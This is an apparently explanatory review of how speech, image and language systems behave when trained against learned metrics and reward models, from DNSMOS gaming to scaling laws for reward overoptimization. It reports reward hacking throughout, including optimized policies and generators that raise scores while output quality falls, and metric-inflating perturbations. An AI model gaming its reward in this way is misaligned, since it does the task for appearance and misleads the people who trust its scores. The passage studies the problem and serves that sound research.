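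This was a simulation, and the organizers based the actual results on a different, hidden test set. But a real case occurred in an earlier contest, the 2023 CHiME-7 challenge, when a team from the University of Sheffield entered systems trained to raise DNSMOS, one of the contest's metrics. *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024) reports that these entries had the best DNSMOS scores. But thirty-two listeners rated the team's leading entry worst of the four systems they heard, and below the unprocessed recordings.

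Close and colleagues at Sheffield later developed that entry into Multi-CMGAN+/+, whose DNSMOS score rose while its output matched the clean signal less closely. Listeners' ratings of the earlier entry suggest that this measure of distortion was more reliable than DNSMOS. If DNSMOS alone had decided the contest, a system that made recordings worse would have won. Instead, the organizers sent the top three teams by DNSMOS and the top three by signal-to-distortion ratio to the listening test, and the only system that listeners rated above the unprocessed recordings was on both lists.

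Ochiai and colleagues point to two contests in 2026 that lack this safeguard and base their final rankings on automatic scores. In one of them, REAL-TSE, a team perturbed its submission and raised its DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18, while the task-specific metrics stayed the same. The team disclosed this in its technical report, which did not include a listening test.

### Why quality fell in some experiments and stood still in others

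The results differ partly because some optimizers could change the sound more than others. Only PESQ kept the PESQetarian's output close to the clean speech, and that output became worse than the noise it was meant to remove. SB-SGMSE+ also had to stay close to the clean recording, and listeners clearly disliked it only at the higher weight. Ochiai and colleagues penalized every departure from the finished recording, and the quality did not change. Changes too small to do harm may also be too small to do much good, so their result doesn't show that the same predictors would be useless for guiding larger changes.

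In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024) trained systems to clean up speech using two losses, the distance from the clean recording and the score of a quality predictor they had built, and varied the weight of each across its full range. With the predictor as the only target, the output was meaningless noise that scored 0.88, compared with 0.67 for real clean speech. When the distance made up a tenth of the loss, the signal-to-distortion ratio recovered from −29.7 decibels to 17.7. But the systems trained on both losses added a short speech-like sound at the same place near the start of each recording, and it grew stronger as the predictor's weight rose. The predictor had apparently learned to associate such a sound with good recordings.

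More weight on the predictor didn't always mean worse ratings. Sixteen listeners preferred the system with 90% of the weight on the predictor to the one with 50%. They heard only three recordings from each system, so their preference could be due to which recordings were chosen.

Mild optimization toward a reward can also improve a speech system. In *Transcript-Supervised Post-Training of Generative Speech Enhancement on Real Recordings*, Richter, Boeddeker and colleagues (2026) trained a speech cleaner to reduce a speech recognizer's mistakes. Listeners compared its output with the original system's at three reward strengths, with positive scores favoring the trained system. The average preference was +0.17 at the weakest setting, −0.03 at the default, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.54 at an extreme setting. The researchers suggest that the gain came from adapting the system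 to real recordings after training on artificial mixtures. Because the reward measured word errors instead of quality, the gain is evidence about optimization strength more than about quality metrics.

Whether the number of targets matters is less clear. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a speech enhancement model on the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy. Listeners chose the trained model over the original in 71% of direct comparisons, while a version trained on DNSMOS alone ranked well below the original. This is the best evidence here that optimizing quality scores can improve what people hear, but it isn't strong. Twenty-one people made ten comparisons each across ten pairings, so each pairing was judged only about 21 times. At that sample size, 71%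 is a split of about 15 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time if listeners had no preference. A version trained on word accuracy alone also came a close second in the overall ranking, so much of the benefit may have come from the word accuracy target.

Text-to-speech systems, which read written text aloud, gave more mixed results. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained one such system on several scores, and 30 people compared the results. Training on SCOREQ alone drove that score almost to its optimum but filled the audio with padding. The system's Elo rating fell 423 points below the original's, so people would choose the original about 92% of the time. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original system didn't prevent the collapse. Training on DNSMOS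 alone, on Distill-MOS alone, or on a mixture of Distill-MOS, a newer version of UTMOS and word errors left the ratings about where they started.

Training with DNSMOS as the only target therefore did damage in one system but caused none that listeners could detect in another. Whether a score is safe to optimize depends on the system and the training method as well as the metric, so finding no damage in one system is only limited evidence that the next will be safe.

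The mixtures that held up also differed in two ways from the four predictors that Ochiai and colleagues raised together. Both mixtures included word errors, which a system can't reduce just by sounding pleasant, while all four of Ochiai's predictors judged only sound. Reinforcement learning also had to work through a speech generator, whereas Ochiai and colleagues could follow the predictors' gradients directly and change any sample of the waveform. No experiment here separates the effects of these two differences. If including word errors made the difference, developers who combine reward models would gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as running the code that a language model writes, than from adding another model trained on similar preferences.

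## Image metrics and image reward models as training objectives

The speech experiments covered only a few metrics each, so they don't show whether a metric that agrees more closely with human ratings is also a better training objective. Image researchers have tested this by training the same network on many metrics in turn and asking people to compare the resulting images.

### Eleven metrics in four tasks

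Before training any networks, Ding and colleagues tested whether they could recover a photograph by optimizing each of 17 metrics. They started from random noise, or from a JPEG-compressed copy of the photograph, and changed the pixels step by step to improve the score against the original. The score improved substantially with every metric. With MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales) and a few others, the optimizer recovered the original. With many of the rest, it produced a picture that looked worse than the one it had started from.

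Many metrics discard information before comparing two pictures, so very different pictures can get the same score. GMSD, for example, compares edge strength at every pixel and uses the standard deviation of the results to measure damage. If the damage is severe but equal everywhere, the standard deviation is zero and the picture gets a perfect score.

Ding and colleagues dropped the worst performers and near-duplicates, which left 11 metrics. For each metric, they trained four networks, one each to remove noise, remove blur, enlarge small pictures and compress pictures. They first trained each network to minimize the mean absolute error (MAE) between pixel values, then continued training it on its own metric. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the ten networks trained on the others, so the optimization worked.

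Then 25 people compared the results for 20 photographs, two at a time, with the original in view. The table gives Bradley-Terry scores, where a lead of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring network's picture about 73% of the time. The second column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on the TID2013 database.

| Training metric | TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Enlarging | Compression |
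|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| MAE | – | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MAD | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| VIF | 0.65 | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
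| VSI | 0.89 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

LPIPS and DISTS gave the best results in three of the four tasks. Both compare network activations, but DISTS is also designed to penalize little when one patch of grass replaces another. In deblurring, their lead over MAE means that people would choose pictures from networks trained on them about 95% of the time. The exception was denoising, where it helps that MS-SSIM and MAE favor smooth pictures, while the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS sometimes kept noise as if it were texture.

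The TID2013 column is almost useless for predicting these results. VSI has the highest correlation on TID2013 but the second-lowest average score across the four training tasks, while LPIPS has the second-lowest correlation but the second-highest average score. Over the ten metrics with both figures, the rank correlation between the TID2013 column and the average training score is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few metrics. MAE, the simplest of the 11, beat seven of the ten perceptual metrics on average, and MS-SSIM was not significantly better than MAE on any task.

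Ding and colleagues also checked the metrics on Liu13, a database of photographs processed by deblurring programs, which addresses the possible objection that TID2013 contains the wrong kinds of damage. FSIM, VSI and GMSD all correlated at about 0.92 with the ratings there, ahead of LPIPS at 0.87, but they were the three worst metrics for training a deblurring network. So a metric could accurately rate the output of existing deblurring programs and still be a poor objective for training a new one.

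The faults in the bad pictures match the metrics' formulas. FSIM, VSI and GMSD rely heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained on them produced ripples beside real edges. Networks trained on MAD left white dots. VIF is the part of VMAF that rewards contrast without a cap, and networks trained on it produced pictures with too much contrast.

### A setting where LPIPS and DISTS did badly

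Ding and colleagues had designed DISTS themselves, although the people who ranked the pictures were not told the study's purpose. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) report a less favorable result for both winners in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*. They trained a small network to alter photographs before JPEG compression so that the compressed pictures would score better on a chosen metric. Then 531 people compared pictures compressed with and without the alteration.

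| Metric | Altered picture scored better | People chose altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Three of Ding's four tasks began with badly damaged pictures, and in the fourth the network had to rebuild a photograph from very little data, so a large part of any gain in the score could come from real repair. Siniukov and colleagues started from undamaged photographs and left compression and reconstruction to JPEG. Their network could at best prepare a picture for the losses of compression, so the main way to raise the score was to exploit the metric's errors. A metric that is a good objective while there is a lot to fix can therefore become a bad one once little damage remains.

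### Changing only the network inside the metric

The 11 metrics differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the DISTS formula and changed only the network whose activations it compares. They made six versions, including one with random, untrained weights, and used each to train the same system for enlarging pictures. The second column below gives each version's average rank correlation with human ratings on four databases. The other columns give the quality of the trained system's pictures on a scale from 1 to 100, first with the metric as the only objective and then with the addition of a discriminator, the second network of a GAN.

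| Network inside the metric | Agreement with ratings | Metric alone | Metric and discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 58.0 | 55.7 |

The version of the metric with random weights agreed least with human judgments, yet it gave better results than four of the five trained versions when used as the only objective. Random filters still respond to edges and textures, so matching their responses can bring an image closer to the original even if the metric weights the differences badly.

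Adding the discriminator brought the five trained versions within half a point of each other, and only the random one did worse. Once a metric is reasonably accurate, making it more accurate seems to matter little in this kind of training. Discriminators are poor metrics. Ding and colleagues found that a discriminator's output correlated at only 0.37 with the ratings in LIVE. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a metric on a ResNet-50 that had served as a discriminator, and it scored 0.66, no better than the same network with random weights (0.67).

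No people evaluated the pictures, which is this study's weak point. The quality figures average four no-reference metrics, which sometimes ranked the systems very differently. In a variant that added a pixel-difference term to the objective, one metric ranked the CLIP-ViT system's pictures first and two ranked them last. Differences of a point or two in the table are therefore weak evidence, although the 16-point gap between CLIP-ViT and random weights is harder to dismiss.

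### Accurate scores with misleading slopes

Researchers use rating databases to test a metric's scores on a few thousand pictures. Training uses the metric's gradient, which is how the score changes when a pixel changes. This gradient can be useless for training even when the scores are accurate.

Suppose true quality is x and the metric computes x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The metric is always within 0.01 of true quality, so its correlation with quality is almost perfect. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign for almost half the values of x.

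An optimizer with a single variable would soon get stuck on one of these ripples, but a color picture of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 values it can change, and tiny errors in all of them can add up. If each value affects the score about equally, N changes that follow the slope move the score in proportion to N. Random changes of the same size partly cancel and typically move it only in proportion to √N, so for this picture their effect is almost 900 times smaller. Databases include random noise but not noise that follows a particular metric's slope, so testing on them can't reveal this weakness.

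Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, measured how far a score can move without people noticing a change in the picture. They tested four no-reference metrics on 12 pictures. For each picture they generated versions with changes of different strengths, and 15 people compared these with the original. The researchers kept the version that moved the score most among the ones that people usually couldn't tell from the original.

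On the original pictures, the metrics' rank correlations with human ratings were above 0.9. When the researchers added the altered copies, no correlation was higher than 0.25, and the correlations for one metric, UNIQUE, were negative. UNIQUE was trained on six rating databases, more than any of the other metrics, so the extra ratings did not prevent the drop. When the changes were allowed to be visible, raising any of the four metrics' scores made the pictures look worse.

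Pictures altered to cause errors in one metric rarely caused them in another. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a second metric to score pictures altered for the first, and the correlation stayed above 0.8 in 43 of the 48 combinations they tried. The errors are largely specific to each metric, as they were when speech researchers raised the scores from four predictors and the score from a fifth hardly changed.

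Metrics also differ greatly in how easily such changes raise their scores. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2024) tried nine methods of raising scores on 15 metrics, each rescaled so that its ordinary scores ran from 0 to 1. They managed to raise scores on all 15, with average gains ranging from 0.10 for MANIQA to 2.59 for FPR. Many of the resistant metrics crop or shrink a picture before scoring it, which may remove some of the fine changes. Antsiferova and colleagues estimated the damage to the pictures with simple metrics such as SSIM instead of asking people, and some of the changes were large enough to see.

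### Reward models for generated pictures

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt, so there is no original to compare the picture with. The reward models that developers use to train these generators are no-reference metrics that also take the prompt into account. Three widely used ones are HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), all three learn from human choices through the Bradley-Terry loss.

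Like LPIPS, image reward models start from a network trained for another purpose. *ReNO* (2024) describes PickScore and the second version of HPS as built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. ImageReward adds a small scoring network to BLIP, another model of pictures and text.

HPSv2 and PickScore learned from human choices collected in different ways. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that HPSv2 learned from about 434,000 images arranged in pairs, with a single annotator choosing the better image in each pair. PickScore's data come from a website that has collected over 500,000 preferences from people who write their own prompts and choose between two results or declare a tie. The source of the choices affects what a generator learns. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that training on PickScore can make a generator produce more explicit images even when the prompt doesn't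 ask for them.

### What over-trained generators produce

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, separately and in combination, and tracked other scores during training. When HPS was the reward, that score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell. PickScore did not rise consistently, even though it also predicts human choices. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse.

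The pictures had over-saturated colors and implausible shapes, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. Adding a reward for pictures that contained the requested objects only partly fixed the problem. Rewards that measured only how well a picture matched its prompt also produced misshapen objects, so these were not unique to HPS.

To test whether the reward models could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one clean and one with visible flaws. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. ImageReward did better, with 133 right and 7 ties. MANIQA was right in only 80, so it tended to score the flawed picture higher. This casts some doubt on the study of metrics built on different networks, which used MANIQA as one of its four measures of quality.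 The flaws in that study were different, however, because enlarging a photograph doesn't usually introduce errors such as an extra arm.

The preference for strong color and sharp detail seems common. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard image reward models put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people. Sharpening and added contrast also raised VMAF scores. Engineers could find the fault in VMAF's formula, but a reward model must have learned the preference from choices in which vivid pictures often won.

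Researchers have measured over-training in several other ways:

- *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) plots ImageReward against FID, a measure of how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set, at every thousand training steps. The plot shows a trade-off between the reward and image fidelity.
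- *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares training methods at the same reward. Two established methods converged on one style, one kind of background and one kind of sunlight, while the paper's own method kept more variety.
- *DiT-Air* (2025) relies on inspection. Its developers noticed that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures, and they stopped training early. The resulting generator still had fewer structural flaws and matched its prompts better than before.

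A reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot detect a loss of variety. If every prompt produces pictures with the same golden evening light, each picture may deserve its score, and only someone who looks at many of them will notice the problem.

Moderate training on these rewards can still help, as the DiT-Air result suggests. On the WISE benchmark, the generator that Hong and colleagues trained on HPS scored higher than the one without this training on realism (0.45 against 0.36), aesthetics and consistency with the prompt.

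Developers now work around the known weaknesses. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes between pictures from more than 100 generators. The developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures to make the model less sensitive to those properties. They still added a separate penalty for reward hacking when they used the model to train a generator.

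### A reward model that keeps learning

The reward models discussed so far stay fixed while the generator changes. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the reward model change too. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward, and collected eight reference pictures for each prompt from another generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever Stable Diffusion 3's pictures scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. They then retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the generated pictures lower, much as a GAN trains its discriminator.

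They compared the result with Flow-GRPO, an existing method that keeps the reward model fixed. Twelve expert raters judged pairs of pictures for 100 prompts.

| Generator | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, untrained on the reward | 21.70 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Adversarial reward | 22.78 |

Flow-GRPO and the adversarial method had almost the same PickScore, but the raters preferred the adversarial method's pictures for image quality 70% of the time. Flow-GRPO's pictures had lower quality than those of the generator it started from, although they scored more than a point higher. Adding a KL penalty removed most of the gain in the score.

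Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's bias, since the adversarial method also improved aesthetics but somewhat lowered image quality compared with the untrained generator. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a small classifier built on DINO, a general-purpose image network, and trained it to separate reference pictures from generated ones. When this classifier supplied the reward, raters preferred the new pictures to the untrained generator's for aesthetics 72% of the time, and image quality improved too. PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90, so it reflected little of what the raters liked.

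Part of the improvement probably comes from the reference pictures. A reward for resembling Qwen-Image's output transfers some of that generator's quality, and it can't identify a picture that is better than the references. But the raters also preferred the DINO-trained generator to one trained directly on reference pictures more than 70% of the time, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement. These percentages come from 100 prompts per comparison, and the researchers resolved inconsistent ratings during the evaluation, so the margins are less certain than 1,200 judgments would suggest.

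### Single-picture ratings or pairs

Image reward models also differ from the older metrics in their training data. DNSMOS and VMAF were trained on ratings of single items, while HPS, PickScore and ImageReward were trained on choices between two images. Xu and colleagues compared both kinds of data while developing Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, an image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team.

For the first reward model, annotators rated single pictures from 1 to 5 on quality and on freedom from structural faults. The model learned to predict a probability for each grade, and its reward was the average grade weighted by those probabilities. The second model learned from pairs of pictures with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both started from the same vision-language model, and their training pictures came from the same pool of generators. After reinforcement learning, the generator trained with the ratings-based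 model produced finer textures and fewer artifacts than the one trained with the pairwise model. Xu and colleagues therefore used ratings for all their reward models of this type.

They suggest that ratings worked better because a rating records how good a picture is, whereas a choice records only which of two is better. The data do differ in this way, but the training method removes part of the difference. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a point to every picture's reward would change nothing. If ratings helped, it was probably because they gave better relative distances between pictures for the same prompt, or because they were cleaner labels.

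The comparison also varied more than the annotation format. Annotators who compared pairs had to consider the match to the prompt first, then structural faults, then texture and finally beauty. Those who rated single pictures judged quality and faults but gave no separate grade for the match to the prompt. The single pictures came from prompts based on portrait photographs, so that reward model may have had more training on skin, hair and faces. Xu and colleagues show the outcome through example pictures for three prompts and don't report how often people preferred each version. A fair test would ask the same people to rate and compare the same pictures under one set of instructions, then have new raters judge the trained generators.

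In a public arena where users vote between anonymous pictures, reinforcement learning raised the finished system's Elo score from 1115 to 1193, which corresponds to beating the earlier version about 61% of the time. But the system combined several reward models with other changes to training, so the gain doesn't show whether ratings work better than pairs. Using ratings also didn't stop the generator from exploiting the reward. The generator turns noise into a picture in 40 steps, and when Xu and colleagues applied the reward training to all 40, picture quality deteriorated within a few iterations. They avoided this by training on only some of the steps, mostly the early ones that determine the overall layout.

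## How reward models fail as optimization increases

Most of the speech and image experiments compared a few finished systems. Researchers working on language models have also varied the strength of optimization in many small steps, which shows where quality stops improving and how it then declines.

### Summaries that improved and then got worse

An early experiment of this kind used human judges. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI language models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid labelers chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy to maximize

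reward model score − λ × ln(q/q₀)

where q is the summary's probability under the current policy and q₀ is its probability under the starting policy. Averaged over summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence, so λ is the price of moving one nat away from the start.

To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version with a range of penalties λ. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. The policies ended up 3.8 nats from the starting policy with λ at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05. The most extreme policy moved about 250 nats.

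Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, people's preferences fell further short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked higher-scoring summaries less.

The 250-nat policy wrote its summaries in a strange dialect. It summarized a post from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics by describing a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and it ended the summary with a plea for help. Other summaries repeated the same misspellings and often closed with "pls halp", although they still conveyed the gist of each post. If a summary uses all 48 tokens, 250 nats is about 5.2 per token, so a typical token was around 180 times more likely under this policy than under the starting policy.

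The pleas may have come from the training data. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a closing question was probably a sign of a good summary in much of that data. In another test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion did so only about 26% of the time.

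The distance a policy can safely move depends on the reward model and its training data, so 19 nats is not a general limit. The team's final policy of the same size moved 18 nats when optimized against a later reward model, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a policy ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The later reward model was trained on more comparisons, including thousands between summaries from policies optimized against the earlier one.

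Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 candidates, to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. People's preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The learned reward models were still better targets, although they also failed under enough optimization.

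### Curves for the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve accurately takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against them. At every step they could measure both the proxy score and the gold score.

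Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d is roughly proportional to how much the policy has changed. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In both, α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how strongly further optimization works against it. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the reward model.

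For best-of-n, d depends only on n, because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the policy's possible responses are ranked by proxy score, each has a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because one draw must land at u and the other n − 1 below it. This density is also the factor by which selection changes the response's probability, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over winning draws, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For the winning draw, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula as long as no two responses tie.

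The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen candidates already achieve about four-fifths of the largest possible gain, and going far past the peak reduces the gain only slightly. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Best-of-n is fairly safe here mainly because pushing it very far takes too much computation. The safety margin shrinks quickly with a worse reward model. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak moves from 1,400 candidates to about 12, and the largest gain halves.

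The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, the peak is about 20 nats from the start if β = 0.4 and about 106 nats if β = 0.3. A developer who estimated β slightly wrong from early training would therefore badly misjudge when to stop. Gao and colleagues also note that the formula can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

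"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The proxy score was harder to model, and the paper found no satisfactory formula for it.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimization degraded quality less. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

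In these experiments, the popular KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much optimization the data can support

The size of the training set affects the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the relationship. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in quality then can't exceed

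σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the budget and the data separately. For the budget, it uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times a response's quality above the mean, where t is any positive number. If quality is normally distributed, the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

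M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside this set gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than find the best of the 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where none of the compared responses helps. This limit comes from the data, so a better way of training the reward model can't get around it.

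If p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, about 6,000 compared responses are relevant to a prompt. Since ln 6,001 is 8.7, the data support at most 8.7 nats of optimization. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats and raises the ceiling on quality by about 4%, from 4.17σ to 4.33σ. The true value of p is unknown, but a tenfold error in it moves the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

However, 8.7 nats is an upper limit, so a developer can't assume it is a safe budget. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and reward model that approach the limit as the data grow, by comparing every pair within a small set of responses. For that construction, ln(p√(2M)) replaces ln(1 + 2pM) and equals only 2.0 with the same numbers.

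In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were error-free, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were wrong.

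The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M, which fit about equally well when labels were noisy. Both are nearly straight lines over this range. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so it can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The law describes a plateau, where increasing K beyond the data limit doesn't change the ceiling. The fits use only the peak of each curve, so they don't measure what happens after it. The reward model in the theoretical construction never causes a decline. It gives each response the average quality that the data imply, so a response unlike anything in the data gets an average score and optimization doesn't favor it. A trained neural network may give such a response a very high score. Too little data can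 explain why gains stop, but a decline requires the reward model to overrate responses in this way.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Some reward model errors only make optimization less effective. When a reward model scores many responses, the highest-scoring response tends to be one that it overrated by chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in systems that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose scores were too high.

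If these errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, they reduce the real gain from a higher score but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves to this effect. Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces the effect, but it doesn't reduce the errors that all the models share. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every response's score does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

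Quality can decline when the largest overestimates belong to bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has only three possible answers. Two ordinary ones each have a probability of 49%, and the third, which the reward model overrates, has a probability of 2%. Suppose the true qualities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the reward model's scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 1. Over the policy's normal output, score and quality have a respectable linear correlation of 0.78. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

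| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking the overrated answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.11 |

With few candidates, selection mostly replaces a mediocre answer with a good one. Once a good answer is almost always among the candidates, adding more only raises the chance of including one that the reward model overrates. A validation set of 100 answers would contain about two overrated answers, too few for the correlation alone to reveal the problem.

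Gao and colleagues think the decline in their experiments comes mainly from the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution, where features such as length may no longer indicate quality. Their finding that larger reward models have a smaller β fits this account, since larger models usually generalize better.

Human data are harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of summary pairs from a policy trained only by imitation and on 62.3% of pairs from the policy trained with reinforcement learning. But agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to roughly 60%, so the reward model's agreement may have fallen only because the optimized summaries were closer in quality and harder for anyone to rank.

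As optimization increases, quality can rise and then fall, but it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

A separate problem arises when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score while having almost no KL divergence from the base model and performing no better than it.

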